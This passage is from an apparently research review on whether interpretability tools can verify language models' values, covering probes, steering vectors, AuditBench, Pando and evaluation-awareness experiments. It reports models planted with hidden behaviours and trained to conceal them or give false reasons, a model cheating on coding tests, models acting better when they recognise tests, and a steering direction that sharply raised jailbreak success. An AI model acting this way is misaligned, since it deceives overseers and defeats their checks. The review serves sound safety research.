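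Su and colleagues tested the neurons by editing their activations. They multiplied the activation of each neuron that favoured the value by 1 + γδ, where δ is the share of prompts for the value on which the neuron was active minus the share of prompts against it, and γ was usually 2. For example, a neuron that was active on 60 per cent of the prompts for conservation and 50 per cent of those against it has a δ of 0.10, so its activation would rise by a fifth. They also stopped neurons that favoured the value's opposite from going above zero. A language model judge then found more of the target value in the answers, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

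Su and colleagues criticise earlier tests for mostly measuring whether a model understands values and revealing little about the model's own values. Their search for neurons has much the same problem because they told the model to play a character, as in the generosity studies. The neurons they found would presumably also exist in a model with no leaning towards tradition or adventure.

The value vectors that Jin and colleagues built are even further from the model's own choices, because they come from texts that GPT-4o wrote. They are directions for recognising and talking about a value. When decoded into tokens, the achievement vector gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and the hedonism vector gave "indulge" and "treats".

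Jin and colleagues also compared the ten vectors with each other in the 15th layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Values that Schwartz puts in the same broad group tended to have similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which his theory treats as opposed. They conclude that the model has "some understanding" of human values and how they relate, though it may not hold a consistent set of values itself. This seems right, because a model could learn from human text that benevolence is related to universalism, just as it learns that Paris is in France.

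Steering with these vectors still works. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play a person who violates a value and then pushed its activations towards that value, its answers prioritised the value about as often as when the prompt supported it. This is a notable result about control, but it doesn't help with verification. A model's representation of tradition can drive its answers when a researcher amplifies it, even if that representation had no influence on the model's advice beforehand.

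### Do unprompted answers reveal the model's own values?

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tried to separate the values a model expresses by itself from those it expresses on instruction. They had several open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations. In one condition, the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model, was empty. In the other, it told the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in each condition by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the difference between the two groups' average activations gave an "intrinsic" vector in the first condition and a "prompted" vector in the second.

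The two vectors for a value partly overlap. To find out what each contributes, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other, then steered the model with what remained. They measured the effect with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to a described person. The table gives the average rise in score across the ten values and five languages.

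| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two vectors cut the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire by almost three-quarters, while the prompted vector kept most of its effect. In free-form answers, both vectors lost about half their effect. Much of the intrinsic vector's effect therefore comes from something the model also uses when it follows an instruction to adopt a value.

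Han and colleagues then examined what the two vectors for each value share. They found the axis along which both vectors extend the most, and plotted the ten axes in two dimensions. The plot resembled Schwartz's circle, with a good fit for the four broad groups and a weaker but statistically significant fit for the ten separate values. The axes for the difference between the vectors showed no such arrangement. The shared part therefore seems to contain the meaning of the values. It also matches the human structure better than the vectors in Jin and colleagues' study did, so the arrangement that researchers find depends partly on the model and on how they construct the vectors.

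Prompting adds a less specific component. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gives a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Han and colleagues suspected that this common direction is related to obeying the system prompt, so they tested it on harmful requests with a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply. Adding the direction raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent in one standard set of requests. This is a serious complication for any study that finds a value by telling the model to adopt it, including Su and colleagues' work and the generosity studies, because some of what this method finds may be obedience.

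The intrinsic vectors reflect the model's leanings more closely, because nobody told the model which value to express, but "intrinsic" overstates what they show. The answers that expressed benevolence and those that didn't mostly came from different questions, so the vector may partly reflect the subject of the conversation. Almost any model will give a benevolent answer to a question about volunteering. Han and colleagues also found an intrinsic vector for each of the ten values, including both power and benevolence. The vectors capture what happens inside the model when it expresses a value, but they don't show how much weight the model gives that value when values conflict.

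### A probe trained on choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from the model's choices. They looked for an evaluative representation, which they define as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, a model may represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. They set three tests for a direction that represents evaluation: it should predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, the model's activation along it for a task should change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it should change what the model chooses.

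Gilg and colleagues studied two openly available models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which one to carry out. The pool included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used these choices to fit a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. Gemma's highest-ranked tasks included writing a comic story set in the world of a television series, and its lowest-ranked included giving advice on bribing employees to leak information. Gilg and colleagues then gave the model each task alone, recorded the activations near the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from them. They call the direction the probe learned the preference vector.

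The probe's predictions for unseen tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear match. But a probe could reach these figures without detecting any evaluation. If a model nearly always prefers stories to requests for help with fraud, a probe that recognises stories and fraud will predict its choices well. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues left out one of 14 topics at a time during training and tested the probe on the missing topic, which lowered the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a task's text as a vector but played no part in the choices. Both models' own activations gave better predictions than the encoder's output, and the advantage grew when a topic was left out of training.

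The encoder is a demanding comparison because its probe was also trained on the utilities and could learn which things people generally speak well or badly of. But a large chat model might allow better predictions just because it represents tasks in more detail than an encoder does. The second test is more informative because it keeps the task fixed and changes the model's attitude to it.

### What happens when the preferences change

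Telling a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" changes how often it chooses tasks about cheese. In both models, the probe's readings moved with the choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. Because the prompt states the preference, the probe might only be detecting a positive mention of cheese. In a harder test, the researchers told the model that it loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should matter more, but the readings still correlated with the shifts in choice at 0.88. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. The task on that subject showed the largest shift of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

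One experiment used an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each into the model's turn, and read the probe at the end of the reply. In Gemma, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones when the model had no persona prompt and acted as its usual helpful assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored harmful exchanges lower in both conditions, by 3.23 points without the persona and 1.01 points with it, so a description of the conversation's content did not reproduce the reversal.

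Gilg and colleagues also tried a persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has an inner life, to check whether any elaborate persona prompt would have this effect. Aura narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

This is good evidence that the direction follows the current character's preferences, but the reversal was clean in only one of the four settings they tried. In the other three, where they read the probe at the end of the user's request in either model or at the end of the reply in Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference without reversing it. Someone using the probe to check Qwen under this persona could have concluded that the model still favoured harmless exchanges, only less strongly.

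### Steering the choice

For the third test, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6 per cent as long as the average activation. Gemma then chose the task with the added vector with a probability of about 0.99. The result was similar when the pair contained a harmful task, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6 per cent limit after looking at the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

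The same kind of steering had little effect on Qwen-3.5-122B. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, it moved the choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering hardly helped. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, so reading the model's preferences accurately gave almost no control over them. The design of the model may be the reason. Qwen routes each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues mention that steering in a single direction tends to be weaker in such models.

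When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, the model surprisingly made the same choice as before on 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 per cent the same. They suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over enough other directions for the model to work without this one. They claim that a direction with these properties exists, but not that it is the only one.

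Steering shows that the direction can guide Gemma's choices, while the removal experiment suggests that Gemma doesn't depend on it to make them. The direction might be one of several copies of the evaluation, which would still fit Fodor's or Dretske's account of representation reasonably well. Or it might be a by-product of a process elsewhere in the model, and affect Gemma's choices only when a researcher makes it unusually strong. Removing a group of related directions at once would help decide between these explanations.

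### One direction for several characters

The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, so it might have captured only the assistant's preferences. To check, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six other characters and measured each one's preferences separately. The characters were Aura, the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, and a slacker whose favourite tasks included simple questions such as whether sharks are mammals.

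The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that captured only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's about that badly. But the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a weak positive correlation of +0.24 when applied to the activations Gemma produced while playing that persona. In all 42 ways of training a probe on one of the seven characters and testing it on another, the probe predicted better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest.

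However, the transfer is far from complete. In 30 of these pairings, none of which included the assistant, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing and 0.67 with those of the character the probe was trained on. The probe's training therefore influenced its predictions more than the active character did. A researcher who used the assistant's probe on an unfamiliar character would partly be measuring the assistant's preferences.

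Steering transferred better than prediction. With the assistant's vector, the probability of choosing the favoured task went from about 0.05 to 0.95, averaged over the six characters. Gilg and colleagues could also use the vector to make the evil persona choose a helpful task, against that persona's instructions. This suggests that the vector doesn't simply make the model more obedient to its persona prompt, which the prompted vectors in Han and colleagues' study seem to do.

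In open-ended conversation, the vector's effect depended on the model's persona. A judge rated how evil the answers were. Steering in the vector's positive direction raised the rating from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona but left it at about 1, the bottom of the scale, under the assistant persona, so the vector has no fixed evil content. However, somewhat stronger steering raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent.

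All these characters came from prompts, and the evidence is mixed for characters produced by training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model transferred to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have traits such as sarcasm or remorse. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probes barely transferred. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. Each worked well on its own character, at 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. Retraining seems to have given Qwen preferences in a form that the old probe could not detect.

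### Why such a direction can't certify good values

Suppose a developer runs the preference probe on a new model and finds high readings for helpful tasks and low readings for harmful ones. If the probe is accurate, the character the model is currently playing favours helpful tasks. But the direction the probe reads works rather like the word "good", which a saint and a sadist can both use sincerely for different things. Finding the direction shows that the model can favour things, but whether its values are acceptable depends entirely on what gets a high reading.

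To find that out, the developer has to take readings for many tasks in many contexts, and the persona results show why this is difficult. The readings could be reassuring in every context the developer tried but change in one where a user or a long conversation had drawn out a different character. In the worst case, as with the fine-tuned sadist, the character changes and the probe no longer registers its preferences. Gilg and colleagues point out that probes for deception face a similar risk, because researchers train them on one set of personas and the deception may come from another.

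The probe is also limited by its training labels, which are the model's choices between tasks. If a model chose misleadingly while researchers were measuring its utilities, the probe would learn to predict the misleading choices. Even honest choices are only about which task to do next, and such preferences may or may not guide the model's behavior elsewhere.

These results affect what "the model's own values" can mean. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences that all the probes tended towards, and found no clear sign of one. The assistant's preferences did not fill this role either. If a single agent underlies every persona, as some views hold, its preferences might have shown up in this search. A dispositionalist would naturally conclude that Gemma has different preferences under different prompts, and that lasting values belong to a persona more than to the network.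 A representationalist could say that Gemma has one partly shared mechanism for evaluating things but no settled evaluations. Either way, a claim that a model values honesty needs to specify the persona, and ideally how easily that persona can be displaced.

### The "value axis" concerns success

"Value" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. There, the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this kind of value in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the Qwen that Gilg and colleagues used. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the player had worked out the criterion and subtracted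 the average activations before the required feature, such as the dash, from the average after it. The difference is a direction for having just done what earns the reward.

The axis tracked whether the model expects to succeed. On competition mathematics problems, readings were lower in attempts where the model stopped to correct itself, and dropped just before it did so. They were higher for correct code than for versions with errors. Steering towards high value made the model correct itself and explain its code less, while steering towards low value made it backtrack more. Among ordinary user queries, requests to extract a number from a passage and return it in a fixed format had some of the highest readings, while "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest. This pattern makes sense if the axis measures confidence, but would be very odd if it measured moral value.

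Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the axis is related to preference. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word from a list. In the model's own answers, the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest reading of all the options rose from 21 to 36 per cent. Readings for the word in the user's list didn't rise in the same way, and steering an option towards high value there didn't make the model pick it more often. In Gemma, by contrast, steering with the preference vector on the words of a task had almost completely determined the choice. Jiang and colleagues infer that their axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds the word.

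A model could therefore have a high reading on the value axis while carrying out a well-planned fraud, and a low one while struggling to help someone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis might still help reveal a model's goals, since training a behavior seems to raise the model's confidence after it acts that way. They leave it to future work to test whether a model trained to behave badly has higher readings when it does so.

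## When does looking inside tell us more than testing behaviour?

Suppose a model has shared money fairly in a series of games, and a developer estimates a 0.7 probability that it has a general tendency to share. The developer then finds that a generosity feature is active. This should raise the estimate only if the feature is more likely to be active when the model has that tendency than when it shared for some other reason, such as recognising a well-known experiment.

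Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let V mean that the model has the value, B the behavior already seen and R the internal reading. Then

P(V | B, R) / P(not V | B, R) = [ P(V | B) / P(not V | B) ] × [ P(R | V, B) / P(R | not V, B) ]

A probability of 0.7 that a model has the value is the same as odds of 7 to 3. If the reading would occur 80 per cent of the time in models that have the value and 40 per cent of the time in models that behave the same way without it, the reading doubles the odds to 14 to 3, a probability of about 0.82. If it would occur 80 per cent of the time in both, the probability stays at 0.7, however active the feature is and however well its label fits. If it would occur 40 per cent of the time in models with the value and 80 per cent of the time in those without it, the probability falls to about 0.54.

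### Counting the same evidence twice

The B in the last ratio is easy to overlook, especially when researchers found the feature by comparing runs in which the model behaved differently. They found Llama's generosity features this way, by comparing runs with a generous prompt to runs with a selfish one.

Suppose a feature is active in 95 per cent of runs where a model gives away half the money and in 5 per cent of other runs, whether or not the model has a general tendency to share. Models with the tendency give half in 90 per cent of runs, and models without it in 50 per cent. If a model has given half, and the probability that it has the tendency is now 0.7, finding the feature active should leave that probability at 0.7, because the feature is equally common in both kinds of model when they give half. Over all runs, the feature is active 86 per cent of the time in models with the tendency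 and 50 per cent of the time in models without it. A developer who put these two figures into the formula would wrongly raise the probability to 0.8, because the 0.7 already takes into account that the model gave half.

A feature found this way can still be informative, but only if it differs between models that behave alike. To show this, researchers need cases where the value differs but the behavior doesn't. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender. In its toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model write the masculine form could be responding to the profession or to the person being male, and the model is biased only in the first case. Testing the model on sentences that resemble the training data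 can't show which one the neuron responds to.

The Dictator Game leaves the same doubt about the generosity features, and more runs of the game won't remove it.

### The case for internal evidence

Lee and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about what interpretability could contribute. A benchmark shows what a model did on the inputs someone thought to try. Understanding the model's mechanism could in principle reveal a fault that hasn't yet produced a wrong answer, and help identify inputs that would expose it. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation can do this only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

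A claim is falsifiable if it specifies a result that would refute it. "This feature makes the model share" qualifies if its proponents accept that suppressing the feature should reduce gifts. An interpretation is reproducible if it holds up across repeated analyses and on inputs unlike those that produced it. A claim is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions, such as whether it will share credit for a piece of work. Most of the evidence about generosity so far concerns falsifiability, with some evidence of reproducibility from other games.

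One paper grades four families of current methods against three standards, and none meets all three. Probing does best on reproducibility but earns only a "maybe" on the other two, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. In one experiment the paper cites, a refusal feature found using chat-formatted text didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. The grades are a judgement about the literature, and a particular probe or feature could do better or worse than its family. The third standard matters most for verifying a value.

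### Can internals predict behavior in new conditions?

There is some evidence that a model's internals can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the variables that drive the model's answer are present in its activations. The other, "value probing", uses the values those variables take (not moral values). Both methods worked well on familiar inputs, and on unfamiliar ones they beat methods that ignore whether a feature helps cause the answer.

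Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could learn a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which also requires the brackets to nest properly. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither, so no test on similar strings could reveal which rule a model had learned. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on such strings, but they disagreed on strings like "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. Some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group relied only on the first bracket.

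Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the rule in how the models processed familiar strings. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which control which earlier tokens it draws on. In some models, a head consistently separated positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. This held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, so it wasn't just a matter of size. Finding such a head therefore meets the condition for new evidence, because it was more likely under one rule than the other in models that behaved almost identically on familiar strings.

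When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, models with one type of bracket-tracking head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect, but models with the other, far more common type got better. In these models, the attention pattern that predicted use of the nesting rule was interfering with it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned statements into questions, another attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but removing the pattern made almost no difference.

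A reading of a model's internals can help verify something without playing any part in producing it. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers but doesn't cause it. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that causal features are usually more reliable for prediction. A developer can still verify a value without a causal feature, but needs one to control it.

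Li and colleagues also found that an intervention's effect on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Similarly, removing the preference vector in Gemma left nearly all the model's choices unchanged, but it might have a larger effect on unusual prompts.

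The main limitation is that Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules and could count how often a pattern occurred with each rule across hundreds of models. A developer usually has one model and no complete list of the values that would explain its behavior.

### AuditBench: searching for hidden behaviors

An auditing game tests internal methods on larger models. Researchers plant a hidden behavior in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In one early game, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. But people can't replay a game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and ran the game thousands of times.

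The researchers made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours closely resemble values. One model gives animal welfare so much weight that it withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are quirks, such as becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

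The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool, and at the end it wrote down ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools used only inputs and outputs:

- having the model continue raw text without the chat format (58.0 per cent)
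- having it write the user's next message (53.2 per cent)
- starting its answer for it (51.6 per cent)

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behavior from documents and had learned to be evasive by imitation. They made almost no difference on models trained by imitation on example conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO.

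The ranking reflects how well each tool was set up as well as what it can reveal, so it does not establish that activations contain less information than outputs. In the top-scoring set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own, the same three techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, no better than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered and tuned the internal tools, but they think further work could improve the results.

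Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. When the investigator wrote the start of the model's answer, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder surfaced a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

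Steering towards honesty was the worst tool, lowering the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so a confession was weak evidence of a fault.

AuditBench is also a better test of finding a hidden value than of verifying one. Every model in it has a planted behavior, and nine wrong guesses aren't penalized if the tenth is right. A developer who asks whether a model is honest needs to know how often a tool would wrongly flag an honest model.

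### Pando: when a model can't or won't explain itself

An internal tool can look useful simply because nobody questioned the model properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this as an inequality. Let D be the examples of behavior an auditor has seen, E any explanation the model has given, W the output of an internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information listed, then

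0 ≤ Acc\*(D, E, W) − Acc\*(D, E) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, E, X) )

The term I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer once the auditor knows everything else. If this term is zero, the tool cannot help, and if it is 0.02, the tool can add at most ten percentage points. This is the same condition as before, applied to the model's next answer instead of its values.

Zhong and colleagues controlled what the auditor already knows by varying the explanations that models gave for their decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input has ten such fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give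 their true reasons, a third learned to give none, and a third learned to give confident false reasons, citing fields that do not affect the decision.

An auditor then saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool. One language model inferred a rule from this, and another applied it to 90 further inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of about two percentage points either way.

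| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

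Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when those reasons were true. Relying on false reasons was worse than ignoring them, and in that case two gradient-based methods gave better predictions. The first, the gradient itself, measures how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if a field's representation changed slightly. The second, relevance patching, is a related way of scoring each field's contribution. The other internal tools added nothing reliable in any condition.

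Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. In one scenario, they checked how much each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule. This accounted for more than half the variation in scores for relevance patching, but less than 3 per cent for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was. Both tools were detecting that the input mentioned oversight, whether or not the model's decision depended on it. A generosity feature could likewise detect that the input mentions generosity, whether or not that affects the model's decision.

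Gradients helped most when behavioural evidence was scarce. With only three decisions, relevance patching added about ten points for models that gave false reasons or none, and the advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. However, a simple program with no internal access scored 78.5 per cent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. The program had an advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, whereas no one knows what form a real model's values take. Still, its score suggests that some of the apparent benefit of looking inside could come from analysing the same behaviour more carefully.

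### Are planted behaviors a fair test?

One objection to these benchmarks is that methods may perform quite differently on a model's ordinary values. The benchmark behaviors come from brief training on one thing, whereas models acquire their ordinary values, if they have any, from an enormous range of text and feedback.

Tests on narrowly trained models could overstate how well internal tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. For example, if a model has learned to keep one word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. A value learned gradually during training might be harder to detect this way.

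The logit lens may have failed in Pando partly because the models were damaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that Pando's models had lost some of their general ability, scoring about 86 per cent of what the original Gemma did on ordinary chat. They retrained 80 of the models with the same rules and a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The more a model's general ability recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule.

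They also planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B that a medical model might learn from real data: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, with and without internal tools. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. There was also no consistent link between how well a model had kept its abilities and how much its internals revealed about its bias. Internals revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. A single success rate for "white-box tools" therefore means little unless it is reported with the behavior and the training method.

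Researchers can avoid planting anything by studying odd behaviors that models already have. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds such behaviors in real conversations and tests their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that returns a random number and gave the wrong range. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

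Each such experiment yields a claim known to be true or false, for example that renaming the inputs would substantially change how often the error occurs. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and asked how likely each claim was to be true. It could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words or as labelled features. They scored it by the chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one. Over 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool produced a statement that X caused Y for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

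Defenders of interpretability sometimes reply that its tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and a cause is easier to guess once someone has clearly described the behavior. Even so, finding the right hypothesis may be less of an obstacle than telling which hypothesis is right.

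These results don't settle the question for values. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviors with a fairly concrete cause that an edit to the prompt could isolate, and "the model cares about honesty" is rarely that sort of cause. They also barred the tools from intervening on activations, because that would nearly amount to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. This excluded steering and patching, which supplied much of the evidence about generosity.

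They are right, though, that tests need known answers. Developers most want internal tools for questions that nothing else can check, such as whether a model silently recognised that it was being tested. There is little reason to trust a tool on these questions if it fails on ones with known answers. Planted behaviours are also useful for studying values, because researchers can decide in advance which models have the value and which only act as if they do. Without such models, nobody can measure the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

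Zhong and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of auditing real models, since a method that fails on simple planted rules is unlikely to succeed on anything harder. This argument is reasonable for the tools in general but less convincing for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders in Pando came from an existing collection for Gemma, so their dictionaries may contain no feature for a rule the model learned later. A value the model already had when the autoencoder was trained could be easier to find.

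Likelihoods measured on planted values would still have to hold for natural ones. Suppose a reading occurs in 80 per cent of models with a planted value and 40 per cent of lookalikes, but in only 50 per cent of models that acquired the value naturally. A developer who used the planted figures would raise the probability that a model has the value from 0.7 to 0.82, when it should rise only to about 0.74. Researchers could plant the value in different ways to see how much these figures change.

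For generosity, the most useful experiment would combine Li and colleagues' design with AuditBench's variety of training methods. Researchers would train some models to share in many situations and others to share only when a prompt resembles an economics game, until both groups gave the same answers on a set of tests. They would then measure the feature on those tests alone and use the readings to predict which models would share credit for a piece of work. If the readings predicted this no better than the answers did, the feature would add nothing to the developer's 0.7.

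## What have internal checks added to developers' own safety assessments?

Tests of a model's values rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. This may not hold, because models can often detect tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, a model may refuse to help with a fraud only because the prompt looks like a test.

Suppose a model helps with 20 per cent of the harmful requests it classifies as real and none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies nine out of ten of a developer's test prompts, it will help with only 2 per cent of them, and the developer will underestimate the problem by a factor of ten. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around the 2 per cent figure but would not correct the underestimate.

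The developer can write more realistic tests, or search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has looked for signs of this recognition in the activations of its Claude models. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. There, Anthropic calls awareness of being tested "verbalized" if the model mentions it and "unverbalized" if only the activations suggest it.

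### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to make the model act as if nobody were testing it. The researchers built four steering vectors from pairs of prompts in which one prompt indicated a test and the other did not. The one that mattered, "Testing vs. Conversation", contrasts an AI being tested in a simulated conversation with an AI simply having a conversation.

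They then steered the model away from each vector at every layer. The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, about the most they could use before the outputs became strange. As controls, they used vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Anthropic measured the effect mainly with an automated audit, in which another Claude model sets up scenarios, talks to the model under test and scores its behavior. Steering away from the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector reduced the model's remarks about being tested and moderately increased its misbehavior. The steered model misbehaved more often than an unsteered Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

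Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners, reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. This experiment used three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Steering away from any of them moderately increased misbehavior, though the rate stayed below unsteered Opus 4.6's. The table shows where the increases came from.

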